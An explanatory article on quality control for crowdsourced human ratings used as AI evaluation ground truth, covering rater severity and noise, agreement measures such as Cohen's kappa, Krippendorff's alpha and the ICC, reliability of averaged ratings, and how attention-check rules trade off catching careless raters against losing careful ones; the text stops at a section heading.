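# Quality control for crowdsourced human ratings used as evaluation ground truth

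## Why do crowdworkers' ratings need quality control?

Quality control for human ratings is how the builders of a dataset find unreliable judgments and then correct them, give them less weight or throw them out. It matters for evaluating artificial intelligence (AI) because much of what people want from an AI system has no answer key that a program could check against. People have to judge whether a summary is clear, a translation is natural or a generated video is believable. The builders of a benchmark (a standard test for comparing systems) therefore combine people's ratings and treat the result, called the ground truth, as correct. A rater is a person who judges items, and an item is one thing to judge, such as a single answer or video. Many raters are crowdworkers, whom the builders recruit through an online platform, pay by the task and usually never meet.

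### From ratings to ground truth

*Generative Action Tell-Tales* (Thomas, Lim and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests how well automatic methods can spot implausible human movement in generated video. The team picked ten actions, such as push-ups and discus throwing, and sampled six real clips of each. They gave the first frame of every clip to five video-generating models with an instruction to show a person doing the action, which produced 300 videos. They then recruited 246 crowdworkers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each watched 30 videos and rated every one from 1 to 10 on how accurately it showed the intended action and, separately, on how smooth and physically plausible the movement looked. The team dropped the raters who failed its checks and used the average of the remaining scores for each video as the ground truth.

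Thomas and colleagues then used the averages to rank the five video generators and to grade automatic judges, which are programs or AI models that score videos in place of people. They measured how closely each judge's ordering of the videos matched the human ordering, using a correlation that equals 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 0.45 on the first scale and 0.38 on the second, while the team's own metrics reached 0.61 and 0.64. Any error in the human scores affects these correlations, because a judge that was right about a video the raters got wrong would be marked down for it.

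Other teams combine ratings by voting. To test whether generated images get facts about the world right, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KnowVis*, had five annotators independently label 288 checkable statements about such images. All five agreed on 83% of the statements. They split three to two on 7%, where one changed vote could have flipped the majority label. Matsuda, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *SLVMEval*, used votes to decide which items to keep. They damaged long videos on purpose and asked five crowdworkers whether the damage had come out as intended. They kept a pair of videos only if nobody called it a complete failure and the votes for clear success outnumbered those for partial success. Under that rule, one careless vote can delete a good item.

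These teams use raters because they don't have the right answer for every item, so they can't check every rating against one and have to compare raters with one another. Their raters are also often less practised than those in older fields that depend on human scoring. According to Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, large educational testing companies keep very large pools of trained raters, many of them long-serving, while AI developers often hire through crowdsourcing networks or for short projects. In a small pool, a few unusual raters can shift the results.

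### Five reasons why two raters differ

The most familiar reason is severity, a rater's steady tendency to score the same items higher or lower than other raters do. The differences can be large. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of generative AI in team creative work, four raters scored the same 148 submissions, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. A harsh rater's scores still contain good information about which items are better, so the remedy is to estimate the rater's offset and remove it.

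Two raters may also agree about which answers are good but spread their scores differently. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe raters who use only 3, 4 and 5 on a seven-point scale, which hides real differences between systems, and others who mostly use the two ends, which exaggerates them. These scores can also be corrected, but this requires stretching or compressing them, not just subtracting a constant.

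Ratings also contain random error. The same careful person, shown the same answer on another day, may give it 70 instead of 75. Such errors have no pattern to correct, but they cancel out when averaged. If a single rating is typically off by 10 points, the mean of four independent ratings is off by about 5 and the mean of 25 by about 2, because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings. *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements* (2026) gives the general result that, with enough independent votes, the average rating converges to the item's true quality, however noisy the individual votes. This holds only if the leanings of individual raters balance out across the pool. If every rater is lenient, adding more of them makes the average more precise, but it stays too high.

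Some raters click at random or give everything a safe middling score without really judging the items, because the platform pays them for finishing. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, mention milder cases with much the same effect, such as a person whose mind wanders for part of a session, or a software fault that shuffles one person's scores among the videos. Because such scores hold little or no information about the items, they can't be corrected, and averaging only dilutes them, so the usual remedy is to exclude them.

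Two attentive raters can also disagree, as when one finds a blunt answer helpful and the other finds it rude. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) lists subjectivity and the rater's identity as sources of trouble separate from error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, similarly distinguishes random variation from systematic variation, which a statistical model can learn. A benchmark meant to represent what people think should keep honest disagreement in its data.

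These causes are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) model 11,143 people's ratings of how hateful 50,070 social media comments are. Their model gives each rater a severity, meaning the person's threshold for calling something hateful. The arithmetic is the same whether an analyst treats that threshold as a measurement error to subtract or as the person's opinion about what hate speech is. A single odd score is even harder to classify. A 50 where everyone else gives 90 could be a slip, a click made without looking, or a considered minority view.

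Sometimes the problem is the item or the instructions. Harvey and colleagues also list ambiguity and impossibility, meaning items that allow several readings or that nobody could label properly. Correcting or excluding raters does not help with these, so the team has to change the task and collect the ratings again.

### A simple model and four raters

Researchers who study video quality have a compact way to write most of this down:

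rating = item quality + rater severity + error

*Notation for Subject Answer Analysis* (2019), a catalogue of such formulas, lists this one as the main equation of a 2014 publication on rater bias. Severity is a number that the rater adds to every item, so a harsh rater has a negative one. (Some models subtract it instead, so a larger number means a harsher rater.) Li and colleagues refine the error term by giving each rater a personal level of inconsistency, which is small for a careful rater and large for someone who scores at random. They also point out that severity is only relative, because adding 10 points to every item's quality and subtracting 10 from every rater's severity leaves the predicted ratings unchanged. They therefore require the severities to average zero, which assumes that the pool as a whole is neither harsh nor lenient.

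The invented ratings below illustrate the model. Four raters scored six answers from 0 to 100. A and B are careful and differ in small, ordinary ways. C makes the same judgments as A but scores every answer 20 points lower. D is careless and scores every answer between 50 and 70, regardless of its quality.

| Rater | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Answer 6 | Rater's average |
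|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| B | 80 | 90 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 35 |
| D | 50 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Average of A, B and C | 80 | 76.7 | 56.7 | 40 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 48.3 |
| Average of all four | 72.5 | 75 | 57.5 | 47.5 | 30 | 25 | 51.3 |

C's harshness does little damage here. It lowers every four-rater average by 5 points (20 points shared among four raters), so the gaps between answers stay the same. D does more harm. In the average of A, B and C, the best answer leads the worst by 67 points. Adding D cuts the gap between best and worst to 50, because D gives the worst answer 60 and answer 1 only 50. D also changes the winner from answer 1 to answer 2.

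D is the least reliable rater, but a project manager who looked only at each rater's average would suspect C, whose 35 stands out, while D's 60 is close to the 55 of A and B. The model separates a rater's severity from their error. Measured against the overall average of 51.25, C has a severity of −16.25 and D one of +8.75. Error is what remains after subtracting each answer's average and each rater's severity. Its typical size (the root mean square) is about 7 points for A and C, 8.5 for B, and 19 for D. C is therefore harsh but consistent, while D, though only mildly lenient by comparison, gives scores that have almost nothing to do with the answers.

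C's severity did no harm only because C scored every answer. The same was true in *Too Late to Prune*, where every rater scored every submission, so severity cancelled out of the comparison between teams. Raters in crowdsourced benchmarks seldom score everything; in the video benchmark, each rater saw 30 of the 300 items. Suppose answers 1, 3 and 5 come from one model and answers 2, 4 and 6 from another. If A scores all six, the first model averages 60 and the second 50. If C scores the first model's answers and A scores the second's, the first model averages 40 and the second 50. The better model now loses by 10 points only because a harsher rater scored it.

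Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found signs in real data that differences in how raters score can change a ranking of models. They reanalysed ratings that OpenAI researchers had collected from 15 trained raters, who scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them language models, on seven-point scales. Many of the summaries had a single rater. T5 had the highest raw average of the models. Once the analysis adjusted for raters' severity and use of the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. One of the two had received scores from a harsh rater who tended to stay near the middle of the scale. The new ranking is less certain than the finding that the ranking changes, because they had to fit their statistical model to each source separately, and they call the work a proof of concept. But if the ranking depends on how the analysis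 treats 15 trained raters, there is little reason to trust a raw average from raters with less training.

Everything so far concerns reliability, which is how consistently other raters would give the same ratings. Validity is how well the ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Harvey and colleagues stress that ratings can be reliable without being valid when all the raters misread an instruction in the same way.

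### Checks before, during and after rating

Before rating starts, a project decides whom to admit. Thomas and colleagues accepted only workers whose earlier employers on the platform had approved at least 99% of their work. Some teams also train their raters. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), a study of whether AI judges favour their own output, used an in-house team trained on the study's guidelines. The project must also decide who scores what. To compare harsh and lenient raters later, it needs some overlap in the items they score, for instance a calibration set that every rater scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish warn that having one group of raters score items that nobody else scores causes problems for the model's estimates. These problems are very hard to fix after the money is spent.

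During rating, the builders mix in items that test the rater. Checkpoint questions have answers known in advance. Spiliopoulou and colleagues made theirs by altering existing answers so that they deserved a low score on a particular quality. They removed any annotator who failed repeatedly and had others redo the work. Consistency items are shown to the same rater twice to check whether the two ratings match. In the video benchmark, 5 of the 30 videos each rater saw were repeats.

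Once all the ratings are in, the builders can compute the raters' overall agreement and their leave-one-out agreement, which is how well one rater's ratings match the combined ratings of all the others. They can apply a calibration correction, which adjusts scores for a rater's severity or use of the scale, and give inconsistent raters less weight. Finally, they can apply exclusion rules, which state when to drop a rater's data. These rules can remove many raters. Thomas and colleagues began with 246 raters and, after three rounds of filtering, kept 121 for the scale on the intended action and 141 for the scale on plausible movement.

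## How is agreement between raters measured?

Few projects can afford to collect all their ratings twice, so they seldom observe reliability directly. Instead, they have several raters judge the same items and measure how well those raters agree. Statisticians have proposed many measures, and the same ratings can look excellent on one and poor on another. The right measure depends on whether the raters picked labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", or gave scores, and on how the project will use the results.

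### Agreement on labels

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If two raters label 100 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe and match on 88, their agreement is 88%. This figure is easy to understand, but some of the matches may be due to chance. Two raters choosing at random would match on about half of the answers if there were two labels and about a third if there were three. The same percentage therefore means less when there are fewer labels.

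In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for luck, now called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Cohen's kappa (κ) measures how much two raters agree beyond chance. It equals (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance if each rater used the labels as often as they really did, but without looking at the items. Pe is found by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products. If both raters call half the answers safe and half unsafe, Pe is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. If they agree on 88% of the answers, κ is (0.88 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.76. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

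Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who both label every item. It counts all disagreements as equally serious, which suits unordered labels but not a five-point scale, where 4 versus 5 is a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5. Cohen later added weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses on ordered scales.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more raters. For each item, the analyst finds the share of all pairs of raters who agree. Five raters make ten pairs, so a four-to-one split has six agreeing pairs and scores 0.6, while a three-to-two split scores 0.4. Po is the average of these scores across items. This standard is less strict than unanimity. The five raters of Yu and colleagues were unanimous on 83% of the statements they labelled, but the average pair agreed on about 92%.

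Fleiss' kappa estimates chance agreement from all raters' pooled labels, so different people can label different items, as crowdworkers usually do, but each item must have the same number of ratings. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that because it pools labels, it generalizes an older coefficient, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa. Cohen's kappa, which doesn't pool labels, treats part of the disagreement between a strict and a lenient rater as chance, so that disagreement lowers the result less. They prefer pooling for judging reliability, because the goal is to learn whether other raters would reproduce the labels. The choice seldom changes the result much. In their example of two raters who match on 70 of 100 items, pooling gives 0.341 and Cohen's kappa gives 0.348.

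Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and De is the average disagreement between ratings drawn from the whole dataset regardless of item. The analyst chooses how to measure disagreement. For unordered labels, two ratings differ by 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and for scores the usual choice is the squared difference. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is why Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023) used it in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* to assess nine existing collections of ratings.

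The same ratings can give different alphas, depending on how the distance between two ratings is defined. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which four observers rate 12 items on a scale from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 ratings missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the five values are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced scores. A reader who sees only "α = 0.85" can't tell how much of it comes from the choice of distance.

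### When nearly every answer gets the same label

Chance correction can produce a low κ despite high agreement when one label dominates, which is common in AI evaluation because most answers from a good model are acceptable. Suppose the two raters again match on 88 of 100 answers, but they agree that 85 are safe and only 3 are unsafe. Each rater alone calls 6 of the other 12 unsafe. Each rater calls 91 answers safe and 9 unsafe in total, so chance agreement is 0.91² + 0.09² = 0.836. Their observed agreement of 0.88 exceeds this by 0.044 out of a possible 0.164, so κ is 0.27.

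| Measure | 44 jointly safe, 44 jointly unsafe | 85 jointly safe, 3 jointly unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| PABAK | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Agreement on "unsafe" | 0.88 | 0.33 |

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on most items, if nearly all the items fall into one category. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which two vets examined 60 dogs for an inherited eye defect. The vets agreed on 53 of the left eyes, nearly all of them healthy enough for breeding, but kappa was 0.18. When the researchers split the agreements more evenly between the two ratings, without changing the number of disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

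About nine in ten of the right eyes also passed, yet kappa was 0.91 because the vets disagreed on only 1 of 58. Skewed labels alone don't lower kappa, but they make each disagreement lower it more.

Artstein and Poesio argue that the low value is correct, though many researchers treat it as a defect of the formula. Reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, and when 95% of items belong to one category, raters who label everything alike will agree almost all the time. They show that when a label is rare, kappa is close to the share of items that one rater gives the rare label and the other does too, out of all the items the first rater gives it. In the skewed example, that share is 3 out of 9, or 0.33, and a correction of 0.07 brings it to 0.27.

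Of the 15 answers that at least one rater flagged as unsafe, both raters flagged only 3, so the ground truth for "unsafe" depends heavily on who was rating. This matters a great deal if a benchmark tests whether an automatic judge catches unsafe answers.

The usual substitutes for kappa hide that weakness. PABAK (prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa) assumes that chance would spread the ratings evenly over the k available labels, which gives (kPo − 1) / (k − 1), where Po is the observed proportion of agreement. *RupeeBias* (2026), an audit of the economic advice that language models give in India, used it to check translations that its raters had overwhelmingly accepted. For a fixed number of labels, PABAK is only percentage agreement on a different scale. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 92.6% agreement and a PABAK of 0.853, which is twice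 the agreement minus one, apart from rounding. Adding labels that nobody uses also raises PABAK. At 88% agreement, it is 0.76 for two labels and 0.85 for five.

Kilem Gwet's AC1 assumes that raters guess only when they are unsure, so a common label no longer implies many chance matches. AC2 is the version for ordered scales. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) found that kappa begins to fall noticeably once more than about 60% of items share a category, while AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. In *Retell, Reward, Repeat* (2026), where people judged stories, AC2 ranged from 0.55 to 0.76 across the criteria and kappa from 0.18 to 0.41. Gwet's assumption is reasonable for careful raters. In the skewed example, however, AC1 is 0.86 even though the raters agreed on only 3 of the 15 answers that at least one of them called unsafe.

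Kappa is always zero when only one of two raters gives every item the same label, because observed and chance agreement are then equal. This happened in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of social media commentary about harms from AI. The rater may have been clicking without reading, or every item may have deserved that label. Telling these apart takes a sample with more of the rare cases.

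In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou and colleagues had three trained raters score each answer on six qualities. Alpha averaged 0.28 and was highest, at 0.47, for helpfulness and completeness. They attributed the low agreement to skewed scores and also reported raw agreement, with all three raters giving the same score 81% of the time. A more expert team rated 210 of the answers as well, and its ratings matched the original ones 91% of the time on average.

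These figures make it unlikely that the scores are often badly wrong. They are weaker evidence that the raters could identify weak answers, because when most answers deserve a high score, a rater who always gives one will also do well on both checks. Yu and colleagues' raters were unanimous about as often but reached an alpha of 0.77. Unanimity is therefore a poor guide to alpha, and a project with skewed labels should publish both, preferably with the agreement on each label.

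### Agreement on scores

Exact matches are too strict a test for scores out of 100, so researchers use measures of how closely the scores move together. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + error variance)

These terms correspond to the quality, severity and error in the simple rating model. The version of the ICC above measures absolute agreement, so differences in severity lower it. The other main version measures consistency and leaves out the rater variance. If different people score different items, as crowdworkers do, the analyst often has to use a one-way ICC, which does not separate severity from error. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures, lists six common variants, so a paper that reports just "the ICC" doesn't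 tell the reader which one it used.

Rank correlation uses only the order of the items. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the ranks of the two raters' scores. To compute Kendall's, the analyst subtracts the number of item pairs that the raters put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, then divides by the total number of pairs. Both suit cases where only the ranking matters, or where the step from 3 to 4 may be bigger than the step from 4 to 5. Neither is affected by how severe a rater is or how widely a rater spreads the scores.

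The four invented raters show the difference: C is always 20 points below A, and D is careless.

| Measure | A and B | A and C | A and D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches | 33% | 0% | 17% |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, squared differences | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

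A and C have a perfect rank correlation although their scores never match. Their item variance is 750, their rater variance is 200 and their error variance is zero, so the ICC for absolute agreement is 750 / 950 = 0.79, while the ICC for consistency is 1. The 20-point gap between their scores also lowers alpha. Percentage agreement is the most misleading measure here. It ranks D, a careless rater, above C because D and A both happened to give answer 3 a score of 60.

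The right measure depends on which raters scored which items. If every rater scores every item, a measure of consistency is enough, because differences in how harshly raters score affect all items equally. Otherwise, the project needs a measure of absolute agreement or Krippendorff's alpha.

All of these measures also depend on how much the items differ, which is another form of the skew problem. A and B never differ by more than 10 points, but they put answers 1 and 2 in opposite orders, so their rank correlation would be −1 if the dataset contained only those two answers. A benchmark of strong models with answers of similar quality will therefore show lower agreement than one that mixes strong and weak models, even if the same raters work equally carefully on both.

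Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, note that earlier machine translation studies measured agreement between raters in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. The measures included Cohen's kappa, matches after sorting scores into seven bins, and Kendall's correlation.

They also tested how well one set of expert ratings could reproduce the rankings from another. On English-to-German translations from 2020, one set scored 96 out of 100 for ranking the translation systems, but 59 for ranking different translations of the same passage. The two scores use different formulas, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide. Some gap is expected, though, because each system's score is averaged over hundreds of passages, which removes much of the error in single ratings.

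### The reliability of an average

Most benchmarks use an average of several ratings, which is more reliable than any one of them. If r is the reliability of one rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability R of the average of k ratings:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman-Brown formula for the reliability of an average of k ratings follows from the definition of the ICC. If the total variance of a single rating is 1, then r of it, the ICC, comes from differences between items and 1 − r from everything else. Averaging k independent ratings leaves the variance from items unchanged and divides the rest by k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.5, one rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of three has 0.75 and the average of nine has 0.9.

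Wong and Paritosh (2022) argue in *k-Rater Reliability* that researchers who use averaged ratings but report only r are reporting the wrong number. Their example is WordSim-353, a benchmark of how well systems judge the similarity of two words. Thirteen people scored each of its 353 word pairs, and research that uses the benchmark relies only on the average scores.

Wong and Paritosh collected the WordSim ratings twice more through Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 13 ratings per pair each time. Between the two new sets, alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. On the original data, the ICC was 0.590 for one rating and 0.950 for the average. They also applied the Spearman–Brown formula to only two ratings per pair, and its predictions closely followed the measured values up to 13 ratings. The relevant reliability for WordSim users is therefore about 0.95, and anyone who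 saw only the 0.59 might wrongly dismiss the dataset.

The same reasoning can show that a dataset is less reliable than it looks. Spiliopoulou and colleagues used the average of three ratings as their reference score. Their single-rating alpha of 0.28 is not exactly an ICC, but treating it as one gives a reliability of about 0.54 for the average of three ratings, and it would take 11 raters per answer to pass 0.8. For helpfulness and completeness, where alpha was 0.47, the same calculation gives about 0.73 for three ratings.

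One concern is that a project could get good reliability by averaging many ratings instead of writing better instructions. Wong and Paritosh accept this concern and recommend reporting both the reliability of a single rating (r), which describes the rating process, and the reliability of the average (R), which describes the data that people will use. A low r with a high R means that raters found the task hard or subjective, but the project collected enough ratings to make up for it.

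The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent and that any new raters would come from the same kind of pool, so a bias shared by the whole pool does not lower R. It also applies only to averages of numerical scores. Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes, which many benchmarks use, so developers of those benchmarks have to collect a second set of votes or simulate one by resampling the votes they have.

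Adding raters makes the average rating more reliable, but it does not raise alpha or r. It only makes the estimates of them steadier. To decide how many raters are enough to measure agreement, Inel and colleagues repeatedly draw random groups of three, four, five or more raters per item and look for the smallest group size at which alpha stops varying much between draws. That many raters can be too few for reliable averages, since alpha can stabilize at a low value with only a few raters.

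### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often describe a kappa as "substantial" or an alpha as "acceptable". Most of these labels go back to Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, which called a kappa below 0 poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch used the labels to describe agreement between two neurologists who had classified patients with suspected multiple sclerosis. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that one example. They did not link any band to the harm that a given amount of disagreement would do.

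The stricter cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.8 come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Artstein and Poesio trace them to a 1980 book by Krippendorff. In 1996 the linguist Jean Carletta summarised the book's guidance for researchers in language technology, saying that values above 0.8 showed good reliability and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Carletta's paper was very influential, and 0.8 became the target. But Krippendorff had proposed the lower limit with great caution, and by 2004 he was calling even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

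Researchers have since applied the labels to measures and uses that their creators did not have in mind. Inel and colleagues treat values near 0.6 as still acceptable and cite Landis and Koch, Carletta and Krippendorff together, although 0.6 is below Krippendorff's lower limit. They add that what counts as low or high often depends on the task. *RupeeBias* applies the Landis and Koch labels to PABAK, which is usually higher than kappa on skewed data. In the skewed example above, agreement on the same 100 pairs of ratings would be "fair" by kappa, "substantial" by PABAK and "almost perfect" by AC1.

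The verbal labels for kappa are even less meaningful when samples are small. Kowalska and colleagues report a kappa of 0.18 for the dogs' left eyes, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.38, which runs from "poor" to "fair".

The cut-offs are therefore conventions with little evidence behind them. They still have some use because a target fixed in advance makes it harder for a team to accept whatever agreement it got. A better-justified target would depend on what the data is for. A project that ranks ten models by average score can accept much noisier individual ratings than one that checks whether a judge is right about each answer. James reports a proposal by Wong and others to replace universal cut-offs with comparisons between repeated collections of the same data, which would at least show what agreement is achievable on the task.

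Wong and Paritosh leave open whether the old cut-offs should apply to averaged ratings. There is good reason to doubt it, because averaging over enough raters can raise any positive reliability above any threshold below 1. For example, if single ratings have a reliability of only 0.1, the average of 36 raters per item has a reliability of 0.8.

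## How do checkpoint questions catch careless raters?

Checkpoint questions, whose answers the builders already know, test each rater individually while the rating is still going on. A low alpha shows that raters disagree but not which of them is careless, and a project usually computes it after paying for the work.

Few papers report using checkpoint questions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), a review of how researchers use human raters to evaluate long AI-written texts, found that only 22% of papers reported any procedure for ensuring the quality of the ratings, and only 6% reported filtering out low-quality data, for instance with attention checks. The true shares are probably higher, since some teams may run checks without reporting them.

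### What the checks look like

The most direct check is an item that experts have already judged. *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013) gives reasons to avoid such items when people rate translations. Experts often disagree with one another, so a reliable rater will sometimes disagree with them too. A rater who is consistently more lenient than the experts may fail, even though a project could correct for the leniency. Keeping only raters who match the experts also automatically raises agreement in the data, so higher agreement is poor evidence of better work.

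Other checks tell the rater what to answer. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study of posts about well-being, added an instruction to pick a particular label to some posts. Raters for *ConVAWG* (2026), a project on synthetic dialogues about violence against women and girls, had to find a quoted line and tick the box beside it. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets standards for telephone and audio quality, recommends a spoken version in P.808, its method for crowdsourced ratings of speech, in which a recorded voice interrupts a clip and asks the listener to choose a certain score. P.808 also calls for clips of known quality and for tests of the listener's headphones and surroundings, because even an attentive listener gives poor ratings in a noisy room.

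Raters can't reasonably disagree with a check that tells them which answer to give, but passing it shows only that they read or heard the instruction. An item with an obvious answer is closer to the real task. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), raters decided whether a passage contained enough evidence for an answer to a search query. The team built its checks from passages that existing datasets had already marked as correct, and added two conflicting arguments from unrelated subjects so that the checks looked like the real items.

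A damaged copy is a real item that the builders have made worse on purpose, like the altered answers that Spiliopoulou and colleagues used. The builders don't need to know what score the original deserves, only that the copy deserves a lower one. This makes damaged copies useful on scales where careful raters differ in severity. A harsh rater might give the original 50 and the copy 20, while a lenient rater might give them 90 and 60, and both would pass.

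### Where the checks go and what a failure costs

Raters who can predict where the checks are can concentrate only on those questions, so *Completing Missing Annotation* placed its checks at random. Projects differ more in how many checks they use and how many mistakes they allow than in where they place the checks. The table below adds three studies to those already described. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) had 328 crowdworkers on Prolific rate how likely one statement was, given another. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) had people label hostile TikTok comments about immigrants. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) used Mechanical Turk workers for tasks that included judging answers from a programming forum.

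| Project | Number of checks | What leads to exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| *Whose Assessment of Distress?* | 3 in each bundle of 30 posts | Failing 2 of the 3 |
| *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* | 5 among up to 30 items | Failing more than 1 |
| *Completing Missing Annotation* | 10% of each task | Failing any |
| *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* | 1 in each set of 10 questions | Failing it, or giving the same answer throughout |
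| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | About 10, 5 and 3 per 100 items in the test, pilot and main rounds | Scoring below 80% in the qualification test |

The TikTok study did most of its checking before the bulk of the work and set a minimum of two checks per person in each round. This saves money but gives less protection against raters whose attention fades later. The six raters who stayed passed every check in the main round.

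Organisers can also respond to a failed check without excluding the rater. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a free tool for running translation evaluations that handles tutorial items and attention checks differently. If a rater gets a tutorial item wrong, the tool shows a warning and won't move on until the answer is acceptable. If the rater fails an attention check, the tool records the failure on the organisers' dashboard and shows the rater nothing. At the end it displays a code that a crowdsourcing platform can use to accept or reject the work. Hiding failures during the task makes sense, since each warning would show the rater what a check looks like. Having other people redo an excluded rater's work, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues did, costs more but leaves no gaps in the data.

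### How many checks are enough?

One failed check is weak evidence, because careful people slip and careless ones get lucky. Suppose a careful rater passes each check 95% of the time, and a random clicker passes a check with two options 50% of the time. If p is the chance of passing one check, the chance of failing exactly i of n checks is

C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i checks go wrong. The chance of surviving a rule is the sum of these terms up to the number of failures allowed.

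Suppose a rater must pass at least four of five checks. A careful rater who has a 0.95 chance of passing each check passes all five with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774 and fails exactly one with probability 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ = 0.204, for a total of 0.977 before rounding the terms. A rater who clicks at random and has a 0.5 chance of passing each check is equally likely to produce any of the 32 patterns of passes and failures. Six of those patterns have at most one failure, so this rater gets through with probability 6/32, or 0.19.

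The next table applies several rules to a pool of 1,000 raters that starts with 100 clickers.

| Rule | Careful raters who pass | Clickers who pass | Careful raters lost, of 900 | Clickers left, of 100 | Clickers' share of the remaining pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 check, no failures allowed | 95% | 50% | 45 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 5 checks, no failures allowed | 77% | 3% | 204 | 3 | 0.4% |
| 5 checks, 1 failure allowed | 98% | 19% | 20 | 19 | 2.1% |
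| 10 checks, 2 failures allowed | 99% | 5% | 10 | 5 | 0.6% |

Removing everyone who fails even one check gets rid of nearly all the clickers, but two thirds of the people removed are careful raters. Using ten checks and allowing two failures leaves almost as few clickers and removes only 10 careful raters. Adding checks catches more clickers while removing fewer careful raters, because the gap between their average numbers of failures widens. Over ten checks, a clicker fails five on average and a careful rater fails half of one. However, ten checks added to 30 real items take up a quarter of the rater's paid work.

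A percentage threshold can be stricter than it looks. The TikTok study required an 80% pass rate and excluded one person who had passed two checks out of three. With three checks, an 80% threshold allows no failures, so a rater who passes each check 95% of the time would be excluded about one time in seven. Raters may well pass instruction checks more often than that, which would make the rule less harsh in practice.

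Checks with more options also catch more random clicking. With five options, a rater who clicks at random passes a check only 20% of the time and has a 0.7% chance of passing at least four of five checks, compared with 19% when there are two options. A project that asks people to pick one named option from a list therefore needs fewer checks than one that asks yes-or-no questions.

The reasoning so far assumes that careless raters guess at random on every item, but they don't always do so. Every check in *Completing Missing Annotation* had the same correct answer, "relevant", so a worker who labelled everything relevant would have passed them all. Balancing the correct answers across the checks would fix that. The StackOverflow study addressed the problem by also excluding anyone who always gave the same answer.

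Raters who work carefully only part of the time are much harder to catch. A rater who judges half the items properly and clicks through the other half passes a two-option check 72.5% of the time. With five checks and one failure allowed, this rater passes 58% of the time, and with ten checks and two failures allowed, still 45% of the time.

### The Direct Assessment test

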